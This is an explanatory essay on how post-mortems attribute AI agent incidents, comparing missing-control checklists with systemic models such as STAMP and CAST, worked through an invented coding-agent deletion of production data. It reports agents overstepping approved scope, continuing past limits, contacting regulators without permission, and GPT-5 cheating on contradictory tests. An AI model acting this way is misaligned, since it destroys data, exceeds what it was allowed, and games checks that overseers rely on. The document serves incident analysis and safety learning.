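# Missing-control post-mortems and incidents involving autonomous AI agents

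## What is a post-mortem, and what does it mean to blame a missing control?

A post-mortem is a written account of an incident, its causes, and the changes that follow from them. Software companies write them after outages and data losses, much as airlines and hospitals investigate accidents. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter that has shaped many companies' templates, lists the usual contents: what happened, what harm it did, how staff limited the harm, the root cause or causes, and the follow-up actions meant to prevent a repeat.

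Companies now write post-mortems about AI agents too. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools over many steps, with little or no human direction between them. When an agent does damage, investigators often disagree about what needs explaining. Some look for a missing control, which is a measure that should prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a permission limit, an approval step or a backup. They write, for example, that "no approval step existed". Others ask why the agent chose to act at all. The first approach, called missing-control attribution or checklist attribution, explains an incident by the controls on a prepared list that were absent or failed.

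Both views have been expressed publicly. SecurityBuzz's *When Agents Decide to "Fix" It* reports that after an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude went wrong, the head of the security company Acalvio said "the question isn't why Claude did this", but why anyone had given an agent live credentials without a circuit breaker. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written database entry, instead attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects to that emphasis because it hides the company's responsibility for the conditions that made the damage possible. Singh also considers the agent's behavior. Developers train agents to persist through difficult tasks, and companies then let them decide how to do the work. Singh calls this freedom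 "delegated discretion", which means that the company gave the agent the power to make its choices and can be held accountable for them.

Some people who write post-mortems object to ending the analysis at a missing control. *The Postmortem Template With No Row for the Model's Inference*, an engineer's essay, describes an outage in which an agent read the written instructions for unblocking a stuck queue, decided that the symptoms matched a different fault, and ran the recovery script for that fault. The instructions were correct. But the template had no field for a wrong inference, so the colleague writing the post-mortem blamed the instructions and proposed clearer wording and a confirmation prompt on the script. The essay dismisses both fixes as useless, which goes too far, at least for the prompt. A person who read it could have stopped the script, and the essay itself later recommends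 human approval for destructive recovery plans. A better objection is that a prompt on one script doesn't prevent the agent from misdiagnosing the next stuck queue.

Ordinary automation seldom raises this problem. A later Google chapter, also titled *Postmortem Culture*, presents a case study in which a bug in maintenance software, combined with insufficient rate limits, took thousands of servers offline at once. Engineers can fix the bug and tighten the limits without also having to explain a judgment made by the software.

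### The deleted-volume example

In an invented example, a company tells a coding agent to repair a test environment, a copy of its systems where engineers try out changes. The agent finds a credential, which works like a password, in a file. It assumes that the credential gives access only to test systems and uses it to delete a storage volume, a kind of virtual disk. The volume held production data, the live data the business runs on, and the backups of that data.

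Deletion needed no approval because staff had removed the agent's confirmation prompts a week earlier. They removed them because the prompts interrupted work 200 times a day. The agent had done 400 similar clean-ups without harm.

In this incident, it is true both that no approval step existed and that the agent acted on an assumption it had not checked. Real deletions can also be described in both ways. Fortune (2026) traced one to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, while the engineer involved wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent".

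### Incidents, causes and corrective actions

When a post-mortem says that an agent "assumed" or "chose" something, the verb is best read as shorthand for a computational process, without attributing human-like intention to the system. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses such verbs this way. To enter the index, a system must pursue high-level goals without step-by-step instructions, make at least three tool calls on its own, and have write access to a computer. The shorthand is hard to avoid because at some point in such a run the system takes one of several possible actions, and investigators need a verb for that.

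*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as an event involving the use of an AI agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the OECD and the EU's AI Act define incidents by harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database also accepts near misses. California's SB 53 partly does the same, covering certain deceptive acts by a model that raise catastrophic risk even if no one has been injured.

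The choice of definition affects which events an investigator sees. If the deleted volume had been empty, the agent would have made the same assumption and issued the same command, but a register based on harm would not have recorded it. Some of the 400 harmless clean-ups may have been such cases. *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), a workbook from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, states that often only luck separates a near miss from an accident. It therefore rates both as equally worth investigating.

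The starting point of an agent incident is also unclear. A fault in a simpler AI system may involve only one input and one output. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's failure runs through a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses, and that the people involved may hold different versions of what happened. The deleted-volume incident could begin with the deletion, with the discovery of the credential, or a week before either, when staff removed the prompts. An investigator who starts at the deletion will find fewer causes than one who starts earlier.

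Root cause analysis (RCA) is a family of methods that work back from an incident to underlying causes that can be corrected. It addresses an old complaint, repeated in HSE's *Root causes analysis* (2001), that incident reports typically explain what happened but not why. The 2004 workbook has three levels of cause. The immediate cause is the most obvious reason for the event, here the delete command. Underlying causes are the less obvious reasons in the system or organisation, such as the missing approval step and the usable credential stored in a file. A root cause is the failing that leads to the others, generally in management or planning. In the example, it might be how the company let staff drop a safety measure, but there are not enough facts to tell.

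These grades can overlap. The same workbook gives a missing machine guard as an example of an immediate cause, and two pages later lists "the guard removed" among underlying causes. Two competent investigators could therefore classify the absent approval step differently while both following the workbook.

Aviation uses a looser term, "contributing factor", which Annex 13, the international standard for air accident investigation, defines as anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. This counterfactual test allows for degrees, which suits agent incidents, but investigators still have to estimate how much a factor mattered. An approval step would have made the deletion less likely only if the person approving had read the request, and at 200 requests a day they might not have. IFALPA's *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023),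 a position paper from the international pilots' federation, proposes replacing "causes" with "contributing factors" altogether, because the press often reads only the paragraph headed "causes". ICAO, the UN aviation agency behind the standard, has recommended milder wording that keeps "causes" but has reports give both the immediate and the deeper systemic ones.

A corrective action is a change made because of the findings. Examples would be restoring the prompts, narrowing what the credential can reach, storing the backups elsewhere, or changing the model's training. HSE regards advice such as telling operators to take care near the cutters as a sign that the investigation stopped too early. Adding a line to an agent's instructions telling it to be careful with credentials looks like the same kind of advice.

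### Three families of explanation

Missing-control explanations rest on a barrier model, in which accidents happen when a hazard passes through gaps in successive defences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the matching strategy, defence-in-depth, as several independent layers of safeguards, so that others remain when one fails. An investigator who applied this model to the deleted volume would find no approval step, a credential with too much access, and backups stored with the data they were supposed to protect. An engineer could start fixing each of these the same day. HSE also tells investigators to identify controls that were "missing, inadequate or unused", but this is the third of four steps, after gathering evidence and analysing causes, so a post-mortem that goes straight from the event to a list of missing controls skips the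 analysis.

Systemic accident models explain accidents by interactions across a whole system, including its management and regulators. The best known is STAMP, by the engineer Nancy Leveson, which treats accidents as inadequate control of a system's behaviour. CAST is its investigation method. "Control" here means the ability to steer the system, not a safeguard on a list. Bengio and colleagues describe a related technique, systems-theoretic process analysis, as looking beyond single-component failures to how parts, people and surroundings interact. That fits the example, where hardly anything broke. The credential worked, the storage system obeyed a valid command, and staff got the uninterrupted day they wanted. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, likens agents that respond to outages to the automation in a control system, since operations work consists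 of actions that keep a system healthy. An investigator who takes that view would ask what information the agent had about the credential's reach, and who could have noticed a problem once the prompts were gone.

Resilience engineering studies how people and systems adapt so that work usually succeeds, and why the same adaptations sometimes fail. A resilience engineer would study the 400 harmless clean-ups as closely as the one that destroyed data. Perhaps the agent had often used whatever access it found, and was useful partly for that reason. The staff who removed the prompts were also adapting, to a tool that stopped them every few minutes. The guiding principle, local rationality, is that an action made sense to whoever took it, given their goals, knowledge and attention at the time. HPOG's *Investigation Toolkit*, a human-factors guide, tells investigators to put themselves in the place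 of the people involved and ask why their behaviour made sense. It is harder to say whether anyone can do that for a language model.

In practice, investigators borrow from more than one family. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reports on 22 failures in a single agent system over about eight weeks, all of which went unnoticed for a time while the automatic indicators stayed green. Its protocol requires investigators to name a trigger, an amplifier that spread the fault and a "concealer", the absence that hid it. The concealer is a missing control. Investigators must also explain why the failure had not happened earlier, by finding which individually harmless conditions had coincided for the first time. In the case of the deleted volume, they would quickly find that the approval prompts had been gone for only a week. A checklist would record that approval was absent, but not that it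 had recently been in place or why staff had wanted to remove it.

### Learning, blame and liability

A company has learned from an incident when its changes make a class of incidents rarer or less harmful, including incidents that differ in detail from the last one. A company can file a post-mortem and complete its action items without meeting that standard. HSE compares causes to a row of dominoes, where removing one near the end prevents only that sequence, but removing one near the start can prevent a whole series of incidents.

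Some corrective actions for the deleted volume would prevent more kinds of failure than others. Canceling the credential would prevent an exact repeat. Requiring approval to delete volumes would cover every credential, but would not stop an agent from overwriting a database. Having the agent check what a credential gives access to before using it would cover far more, but nobody could promise that it would work every time. *The Postmortem Template With No Row for the Model's Inference* makes the same point about agents in general, and concludes that a team should commit to lowering a measured failure rate rather than to eliminating the failure.

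Such rates are hard to estimate from experience. If one clean-up in 400 goes wrong on average and the company changes nothing, there is still about a 37% chance that the next 400 will all pass without harm, and the last post-mortem would seem to have worked.

Learning is a separate task from assigning blame or liability. Annex 13, as quoted in SKYbrary's *Introduction to Accident Investigation* (2023), makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. The reason is largely practical, since people who expect punishment stop reporting problems. Google therefore asks its engineers to write post-mortems on the assumption that everyone involved meant well and acted properly on the information they had. This practice protects the staff who removed the prompts, but it is no reason to leave out the agent's unchecked assumption, since describing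 how a model reached a decision punishes nobody.

Keeping the two tasks apart is difficult when one document has to serve both. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the goal of incident reporting remains undefined, and that reports may have to support audits and court cases as well as reconstruction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) urges insurers to use the claims process to push for reports that go well beyond the immediate technical failure and cover the agent's errors, surroundings and design. Insurers handling a claim also need to establish who pays. "No approval step existed" points towards the deployer, the organisation that put the agent to work, while "the agent ignored a risk" points towards the developer that trained the model. Even when both statements are true, each company has a motive to prefer the one that points towards the other. HSE separates the tasks by having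 investigators establish the causes before anyone considers whether individuals acted wrongly.

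## How does missing-control attribution work, and when can its findings be trusted?

To explain an incident by its missing controls, an investigator usually writes a timeline of the event, compares it with a prepared list of controls, and marks every control that was absent or failed. The investigator then asks whether each marked control would have stopped the event had it been in place and working. If so, adding or repairing that control becomes a corrective action, ideally with a named owner and a deadline.

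For the deleted volume, an investigator with a short list might write down the following.

| Control on the list | State at the time | Would it have stopped the loss? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval before deletion | Staff had removed it a week earlier | Yes, if the approver read the request | Restore the prompt for storage volumes |
| Credential limited to test systems | The credential also reached production | Yes | Narrow the credential |
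| No credentials in readable files | The agent found one in a file | Probably | Move credentials to a secure store |
| Backups separate from live data | Both were on the same volume | No, but the company could have restored the data | Move the backups |

This could take an afternoon, and all four actions are sensible, but the answers in the third column aren't equally solid. An engineer can check the answer about the credential by narrowing the credential's permissions and trying to delete a dummy volume, but no similar test works for the answer about approval, because it depends on the approver's attention.

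The agent's unchecked assumption is not in the table. An investigator could add it by rewording it as an absence, such as "no step required the agent to verify what a credential reaches." Almost any decision can be reworded as a missing control. SKI's *Accident Analysis and Barrier Function (AEB) Method* (2000), a manual from Sweden's former nuclear inspectorate, similarly models an accident as a series of human and technical errors in which a barrier could in principle halt the series between any two errors. If that's right, an investigator who looks for a missing barrier will find one in every incident, so the useful information is which barrier was missing and how much difference it would have made.

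### Where the lists come from

Safety engineers developed these steps for factories, refineries and power plants. In its 2001 review of root cause methods, HSE concluded that an effective investigation needs ways to set out the sequence of events, identify the critical failures in it, and investigate the management and organisational factors that allowed those failures. Missing-control attribution covers the sequence and the failures, but it covers management only if the investigator goes on to ask why each control was missing.

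The comparison with a list comes from barrier analysis. In its classical form, which Gibson introduced and Haddon popularised, an accident happens when people lose control of dangerous energy and no effective barrier separates it from what it can harm. *Root Cause Analysis Following an Event at a Nuclear Installation*, a 2015 manual from the UN's nuclear agency, IAEA, sets out the modern procedure. The investigator identifies the hazard and the target, lists every barrier that could have protected the target, judges how each one performed, works out why the failed ones failed, and assesses how each failed or missing barrier affected the outcome. The table above covers most of this, but not why the barriers failed. IAEA also asks investigators to record the barriers that worked and kept the event from being worse, which a list of missing controls leaves out.

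The IAEA illustrates barrier analysis with psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each barrier is a slice with holes, and harm occurs when the holes line up. Larouzee (2020) reports in *Good and bad reasons* that Reason developed the model in several steps over about ten years, directly influenced by John Wreathall. The model became extremely popular. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* quotes the safety expert Ronald Westrum, who recalled a conference where six speakers in a row showed the diagram.

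Reason's model is broader than a checklist. As *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains, it separates active failures, the errors and violations of frontline workers, from latent failures such as poor management decisions or flawed design. In the deleted-volume example, the delete command would be the active failure, if an agent can stand in for a frontline worker. The latent failures would include a tool that interrupted people so often that they switched off its prompts. The model fits this example poorly in one respect, because its holes are usually described as opening and closing at random, whereas staff opened this one on purpose. Turning the prompts back on will not fix the frequent interruptions that led staff to switch them off.

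Industry also turned these ideas into standard lists of causes. In aviation, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System converts Reason's model into 19 categories of cause at four levels, from unsafe acts to organisational influences. Shell funded the research behind Tripod Beta, a method that starts from failed controls and works back to weaknesses in management. Japan's nuclear safety organisation drew up a list of 137 questions under six headings, which range from individual psychology to corporate governance. The regulator used it to check the root cause analyses that plant operators submitted.

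A well-known failing of lists like these is that they can present an immediate cause as a root cause. In *Accident investigation*, a 2008 article about guidance for the petroleum industry, Gall describes an incident form on which the user could tick "lack of/or inadequate procedures" as a root cause. Gall objects that this names only the most obvious immediate cause, and that the analyst still has to ask why. In the deleted-volume example, "no approval step" is the same sort of entry. Asking why the step was missing leads to the interruptions, and then perhaps to why the tool asked for approval of harmless actions at all. If a company restores the prompts without asking these questions, it should expect its staff to remove them again.

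Gall also explains why the type of error matters. If a panel operator reaches for the right control and hits the one beside it, which is a slip, the company can move the controls apart. If the operator believed the wrong control was the right one, which is a mistake, moving them won't help. Similarly, a prompt that makes the agent confirm the name of the volume might catch a mistyped identifier, but it wouldn't correct a false belief that the credential reaches only test systems, since the agent would confirm the deletion on the same belief. The table has a single entry, "approval before deletion", for both cases.

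### What the method does well

Gall would keep lists. The guidance includes one as a memory aid, and Gall calls the examination of barriers essential to making improvements. The main advantage of barrier analysis is speed. In IAEA's comparison of techniques, it takes a short time and needs minimal training, though it does need someone who knows the system well enough to recognise all the barriers. Most incidents are small, and a long investigation of each would be a waste. SKI's *Study on developments in accident investigation methods* (2008) describes one of the more thorough methods as possibly too powerful and time-consuming for simple events.

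Using the same list also makes post-mortems easier to compare. If fifty post-mortems use it, a company can count how many involved a credential with too much access, which is hard to do with fifty free-form narratives. The IAEA credits the Japanese list with this benefit, because a regulator can combine the findings of separate analyses and look for what they have in common. However, the list describes a typical ideal organisation, so analysts may have to adapt it to the one they are studying.

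A company that deploys somebody else's model can also correct permissions more easily than the model's judgment. An administrator can narrow a credential today and show tomorrow that the change works, but the company can't retrain the model and may not know whether the developer's next version will behave better. So, on this argument, it makes sense to fix permissions and leave judgment alone. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, gives a similar argument about people, contrasting an approach that blames individuals with one that concentrates on the conditions under which they work. Hospital safety specialists also rank corrective actions by how little they rely on anyone behaving differently, and a narrower credential ranks well on that scale.

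I find nothing wrong with this as advice on what to do first.

Missing-control attribution is weaker as an account of causes, because where the analysis ends depends on what the investigator can change. The IAEA's rule for cause-and-effect analysis is to stop at the farthest cause that the operating organisation can correct. A nuclear plant can correct its own training, procedures and management, so its investigators can trace causes back that far. If an AI agent deletes data, a company that rents the agent from a developer will stop at permissions and approvals, while the developer, investigating the same deletion, could go on to the model's training.

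### Ten incidents out of ten

In 2026 a lab at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, analysed ten incidents involving AI agents and found required controls absent in all ten. The lab says that it selected the cases and that the analysis is unofficial and AI-assisted. The finding is strong evidence that the missing controls caused the incidents only if few deployments without incidents lack the same controls.

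Suppose that 90% of agent deployments lack a certain control, and that the control makes no difference to the risk. Each incident then has a 90% chance of coming from a deployment without it. An analyst reviewing ten unrelated incidents would therefore find this useless control missing in all ten about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

If the control works perfectly, incidents happen only where it is absent, so all ten incidents would lack it. This result is only about three times as likely with a perfect control as with a useless one (1 divided by 0.35), which is weak evidence for such a large difference. It would take 29 incidents in a row without the control to bring the chance of a coincidence below 5%. If only half of all deployments lacked the control, ten incidents would be plenty, because the chance of a coincidence would be about one in a thousand.

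Long lists of controls make this worse. If a list has 20 controls, and each is present in 90% of deployments independently of the others, about 88% of deployments will lack at least one. An analyst who counts every incident in which a listed control was missing will therefore get a high percentage, whatever caused the incidents.

The remedy is to look at deployments where nothing went wrong and count how many of them lack the control. The ten cases come with no such count. A single company can make a similar comparison from its own records, using what IAEA calls change analysis. The investigator compares the event with an occasion when the same task went well, with a similar task, or with a simulation, and treats every difference as a possible cause. In the deleted-volume example, the company can compare the event with the 400 harmless clean-ups. If the backups had been on the same volume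 throughout, their location can't explain why this clean-up went wrong and the others didn't, although it does explain why the company couldn't recover. One real difference from the clean-ups of earlier weeks is that the prompts had been removed. Another may be that the agent had never come across a production credential before. IAEA cautions that change analysis finds direct causes, not root causes, and can miss gradual changes.

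A control can be worth adding even if its absence was not distinctive, which is a good reply to the base-rate objection. If nine houses in ten had no smoke alarm, most burnt houses would have had none, and counting them would show very little about alarms. People would still be right to install alarms, because they are cheap and it is clear how they work. Similarly, separate backups let a company recover from a deletion by an agent, an employee or a faulty script, and their value is clear without incident statistics.

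The reply works less well for controls whose benefit depends on how people use them, such as approval prompts. A company choosing between prompts and backups needs to know how much each would reduce its losses, and a tally of absent controls doesn't measure that. The company could learn more by mixing a few harmless test requests with the real ones and counting how many the approvers catch.

### What an audit of 22 incidents found about the agents

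*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audits 22 incident reports published between January 2025 and September 2026. In each incident, an agent produced, or tried to produce, an effect outside the scope its operator had approved. In 20 of the 22, the environment allowed the effect. In 19, the reports mention open network access from an environment that should have been isolated, alone or together with another weakness such as an exposed credential.

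The figure of 20 gives little support to missing-control attribution because it follows almost automatically from the choice of cases. An effect outside the approved scope can occur only where the environment permits it, and the two exceptions were experiments whose designers kept the effect inside a sandbox. The 19 cases of open network access are more informative because they show that one particular weakness recurs, but they too lack a comparison with test environments where no incident occurred. Only one of the 22 incidents happened in ordinary deployment, so the audit mostly concerns developers' and evaluators' own tests.

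Bouke also recorded what the agents did when they reached a limit. According to the reports, the agent continued instead of stopping or asking a human in 13 of the 22 incidents. Five other reports don't mention stopping. The remaining four incidents varied. Google's Gemini stopped each of its three intrusions once it recognised that the target was real, and a research model at Anthropic stopped after it had already compromised an unrelated machine. Another agent contacted regulators and the media without permission. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a configuration fault blocked the command, and the agent tried to give up seven more times. A missing control is a very good explanation of why that run continued.

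These codings are approximate. A second reader coded the same reports without seeing the first set of answers. The two sets agreed on the question of stopping in 77% of cases, but on whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules in only 55%, mainly because many reports don't include that information.

Bouke concludes that loss of control often came from persistent agent behaviour meeting a permissive environment, and expresses this as a product. The chance that an agent oversteps on a given attempt, *e*, equals the chance that it tries to, *a*, times the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed, *b*:

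*e* = *a* × *b*

If an agent tries to overstep on 2% of its attempts and the environment lets half of those through, the agent oversteps on 1% of its attempts. Halving either number lowers that to 0.5%, so the formula gives no reason to call one factor the real cause and the other a mere condition. Bouke adds that the two factors aren't fully separate properties of the agent and the environment, because what an agent tries depends partly on what its environment offers and on which of its earlier attempts failed.

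The number of attempts also matters. In one of Bouke's worked examples, an agent has a 1% chance of overstepping on each attempt and an equal chance of finishing its task properly. Over ten attempts, the chance that it oversteps is about 9%. The Swiss cheese model has no obvious place for this, since its holes line up by luck, and an agent that keeps trying creates more opportunities for that to happen. A limit on retries is therefore a control in its own right, and so is a working way to stop.

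Incident reports seldom contain the data needed to estimate *a* or *b*. People write them after an effect has occurred, so they describe the attempt that succeeded and rarely count the ones that the environment blocked. Suppose that the agent in the deleted-volume example had issued thirty delete commands against production systems during its earlier clean-ups, and that the storage system had refused them all. The table of missing controls would be the same, but the company would have much more reason to worry about the agent. The company's access logs might show whether the agent had made such attempts.

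The audit also gives some reason to think that deployers can influence an agent's judgment. Bouke reports an experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026) in which agents overstepped in 62% of runs. When the experimenters restored the limits they had originally given the agents, the rate fell to zero, even though the tools for overstepping still worked. In a separate benchmark, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini gave GPT-5 coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that it could pass only by cheating. It cheated in 54% of cases, and in 9% once it could flag a task for a human. Bouke notes that this drop doesn't establish whether the model became less inclined to cheat or just used the alternative it was given. Both results come from test scenarios, so a rate of zero there doesn't guarantee the same in production. Still, a deployer can restate limits and add a way to escalate without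 retraining the model.

### What investigators look for

A prepared list also influences what an investigator notices. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals. All eight used complex linear models, a class that includes the Swiss cheese model, in which several failures at different levels of an organisation combine into a chain that ends in an accident. The manuals generally considered human, technical, organisational and informational factors. The researchers concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its accident model, and that those causes then typically become the specific problems the organisation fixes, a principle they call "What-You-Find-Is-What-You-Fix".

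A company that uses the four-line table is likely to repeat this pattern, finding and closing gaps in approvals, credentials and backups. After the next incident, somebody may add a fifth line for whatever was missing, but the table will still omit the agent's habit of acting on unchecked assumptions unless someone deliberately looks for it. Britain's Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) describes a related bias in which investigators stop gathering evidence when they think they have found "the cause". A list brings them to that point early, because the first missing control already looks like an answer.

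The study examined manuals, so it shows what investigators are likely to look for, not how often they reach wrong conclusions. Practice may also differ from the manuals. Gall writes that the petroleum industry's leading investigators rarely use a specific method and instead rely on experience, large sheets of paper and a willingness to keep asking questions. A software engineer who fills in a post-mortem template twice a year has less experience and probably follows the template more closely.

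Some critics draw a stronger conclusion than the study of manuals can support. An article in a safety bulletin from IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, argues that modern process plants are too complex and interlocking for linear models, and that causal reasoning itself is no longer sufficient. But in the deleted-volume example, a linear account correctly predicts that a narrower credential would have saved the data. A more modest claim, which *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* also makes, is that the assumptions in any accident model shape the analysis and so its results. This applies to the critics' preferred models too. An investigator who expects to find faulty interactions across a whole system will probably find some, and would have to show that correcting them does more good than narrowing the credential.

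## How do systemic accident models explain the same failure?

An investigator who uses a systemic accident model would ask why the approval step was missing. Staff had removed it on purpose, for a reason that seemed good at the time, and no harm followed for a week. Much of the thinking about how sensible decisions like this one combine to cause an accident goes back to Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who first designed safety systems for hazardous process plants and later also studied managers and regulators.

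### How work drifts towards an accident

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes everyday work as movement within three boundaries, past which the organisation fails financially, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work becomes unsafe. People constantly try small variations in how they do things, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers press for efficiency, and workers look for the way that takes the least effort. Both pressures tend to move work towards the safety boundary, even though nobody intends it.

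Staff who had to answer 200 prompts a day were close to the workload boundary. Switching the prompts off gave them immediate relief, and they could not see the added danger. Rasmussen regards this lack of visibility as a side effect of defence in depth. Where several defences overlap, breaching one has no visible effect, so the defences tend to decay under cost pressure. How much danger one person adds also depends on what other people have done to the remaining defences. Switching off the prompts would have mattered much less if nobody had left a production credential in a file, and the staff who switched them off may not have known about the file.

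One of Rasmussen's cases is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for the ship's design, the harbours, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable had each tried to save time or money in their own department. Together, their decisions impaired the ship's stability and changed how it docked, and none of these people could easily have seen the combined effect.

Rasmussen concludes that such accidents are waiting for a trigger, and that if a safety measure had blocked one trigger, another would very likely have set off the accident later. That conclusion is too strong for the deleted volume, because separate backups would have saved the data from this trigger and most others. Rasmussen's evidence also has the same weakness as the count of ten incidents out of ten. Almost every company is under pressure to cut costs, including those that never have a serious accident,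 so finding that pressure at Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge doesn't show how much it contributed to those accidents.

The theory is more useful for predicting what happens to a control after a company adds it. Rasmussen warns that when designers widen a safety margin, people often adapt and use it up, and that safety campaigns work only while someone keeps up the pressure. On this view, the more promising remedy is to make the boundary visible to whoever works near it. In the example, the storage system could include the word "production" in its reply to any command that concerns live data.

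Rasmussen's theory also led to a charting method, AcciMap. The analyst sorts causes into six levels, from equipment and surroundings at the bottom to government policy and budgets at the top, and draws arrows to show how one influenced another. Rasmussen illustrated the method with an accident in which a truck ran off the road and spilled oil into a drinking-water supply. The chart starts from the snow and the narrow road, passes through the driver's planning and the transport schedules, and ends with road maintenance budgets and national transport policy.

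In an AcciMap of the deleted volume, the credential file and the shared volume would be at the bottom. The deletion and the removal of the prompts would be one level up, below any decisions managers had made about deadlines and about who may change an agent's permissions. The top levels might be nearly empty, as they often are. *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 published applications of four methods. In the AcciMaps the reviewers could compare, analysts had recorded an average of 13.4 factors at the level of physical processes and people's actions, and 3.2 at the level of government. The reviewers suspect that the difference reflects the information analysts could get, and not necessarily where accidents come from.

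### Controllers, feedback and false models

The arrows on an AcciMap show influence, but not what the people involved knew. Underwood and Waterson found in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (2013) that the chart has no place for feedback that managers should have received but didn't. That feedback is central to STAMP, which Leveson presented in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004).

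In STAMP, a controller is anything that directs a process, such as a thermostat, a pilot, a manager or an AI agent. It issues control actions (commands, settings or rules) and receives feedback about their effects. To choose its actions, it needs a process model, which represents the state of whatever it controls. A thermostat's process model is little more than a temperature reading, so a controller can have one without human-like beliefs. Controllers form a hierarchy in which each level limits the behaviour of the level below. An accident happens when this structure fails to enforce a safety constraint, a condition the system must meet to stay safe.

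A controller with a false process model can issue a command that would be correct in the situation the model represents but disastrous in the real one. This can happen without any component failing, and *STPA Handbook* makes the same point about accidents in general. Leveson (2004) accepts that a chain of events explains an accident well when a physical part breaks. It is harder to fit software that does exactly what its instructions require into such a chain.

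STAMP is the basis for two main techniques. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) presents STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis) as the technique for finding hazards during development and CAST as the technique for analysing accidents.

### The deleted volume in nine steps

Underwood and Waterson summarise CAST in nine steps taken from Leveson's 2012 textbook. Investigators may change the order. The steps might apply to the deleted volume as follows.

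1. **Identify the system and the hazard.** The system includes the storage, the agent, the staff who run it and the managers above them. The hazard is that an automated process can destroy data the company cannot get back.
2. **State the safety constraints.** Nobody and nothing may delete production data without the agreement of someone who knows what the volume holds. The company must also be able to restore any volume it loses.
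3. **Document the control structure.** Staff gave the agent tasks and permissions. In the other direction, the agent's prompts told staff what it was about to do.
4. **Determine the events leading to the loss.** Staff removed the prompts, the agent found the credential, and a week after the removal it deleted the volume. An investigator with a list of controls would begin with the same timeline.
5. **Analyse the physical level.** The storage system obeyed a valid command. It also held the backups on the volume that the command destroyed.
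6. **Analyse the higher levels.** For each controller, the investigator records its safety responsibilities, its unsafe decisions, the reasons for them and the context.
7. **Examine coordination and communication.** Somebody left a production credential in a readable file, perhaps expecting only colleagues to open it. Other people switched off the prompts. The investigator would ask whether either group knew what the other had done.
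8. **Determine how the system changed over time.** The company went from approving every action to approving none, and a long run of harmless clean-ups had probably made the prompts look pointless.
9. **Generate recommendations.** Each one should restore a constraint, or the feedback that a controller needs to enforce it.

The sixth step takes the most work. A summary might look like this, though the last row is a guess that the investigator would have to check with the managers.

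| Controller | What its process model got wrong | Feedback that could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The credential reached only test systems | The credential's permissions, or a "production" label on the volume |
| Staff running the agent | The agent could affect only the test environment | A record of the credentials the agent used |
| Managers | Staff still approved the agent's deletions | A notice that staff had switched off a safety measure |

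The staff did get feedback from 400 clean-ups that ended well. But a clean-up that used an overly powerful credential and happened to harm nothing would have looked the same to them as one that stayed within the test environment, so every success could strengthen a false model. A list of missing controls would not have revealed this problem, because the staff were misled by information they did receive.

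The list would also have left out the prompts' second function, which was to show staff what the agent was doing. The table of missing controls includes approval only as a barrier that staff took down, while the control structure includes both functions, which staff lost when they switched the prompts off. This changes the recommendation, because restoring all 200 prompts a day would bring back a signal that nobody has time to read. The company could instead have the storage system ask for approval only when a command would delete production data, and send staff a short daily list of any credentials the agent had used for the first time.

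The investigator with the list would have been just as accurate about the credential and the backups, and much quicker. An investigator can see that backups shouldn't be on the volume they protect without a diagram of the company's management.

The nine steps also require the investigator to ask why each control was missing, which a list of missing controls does not. Investigators who skip that question fall for "root cause seduction", according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*. They settle on an operator's error or a technical fault and fix that symptom but not the process that produced it, so the same accident can happen again.

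### What happens when researchers compare the methods

A good example does not prove that the method works. Researchers have tried to test it by applying several methods to one accident.

*Systems-based accident analysis methods* (Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter, 2012) compares AcciMap, STAMP and HFACS, aviation's classification of causes based on the Swiss cheese model, by applying each to the Mangatepopo gorge tragedy in New Zealand, in which six students and their teacher drowned on a guided walk. The results differed significantly, but a different analyst applied each method, so some of the difference may have come from the analysts. The researchers recommended a modified AcciMap with a standard set of failure types for each field, which would restore one advantage of a checklist.

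Underwood and Waterson compared three methods on the derailment of an express train at Grayrigg in England in 2007, which killed one passenger. A set of points, the movable rails that divert a train from one track to another, had come apart. A local manager had agreed to inspect them five days before the derailment but forgot. The maintenance records wrongly showed the inspection as done. In STAMP's terms, the records gave everyone who relied on them a false process model.

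One of the researchers analysed the official report using STAMP and the Australian transport investigators' version of the Swiss cheese model, and the other used AcciMap. All three methods led them to look beyond the track workers to management and regulation. STAMP showed feedback and responsibilities most clearly, but it took about twice as long as either of the others and spread its results over several documents, while the others each summarised the accident on one page. Underwood and Waterson concluded that the Swiss cheese model was still viable and that the Australian version suited working investigators, but that STAMP might suit researchers better.

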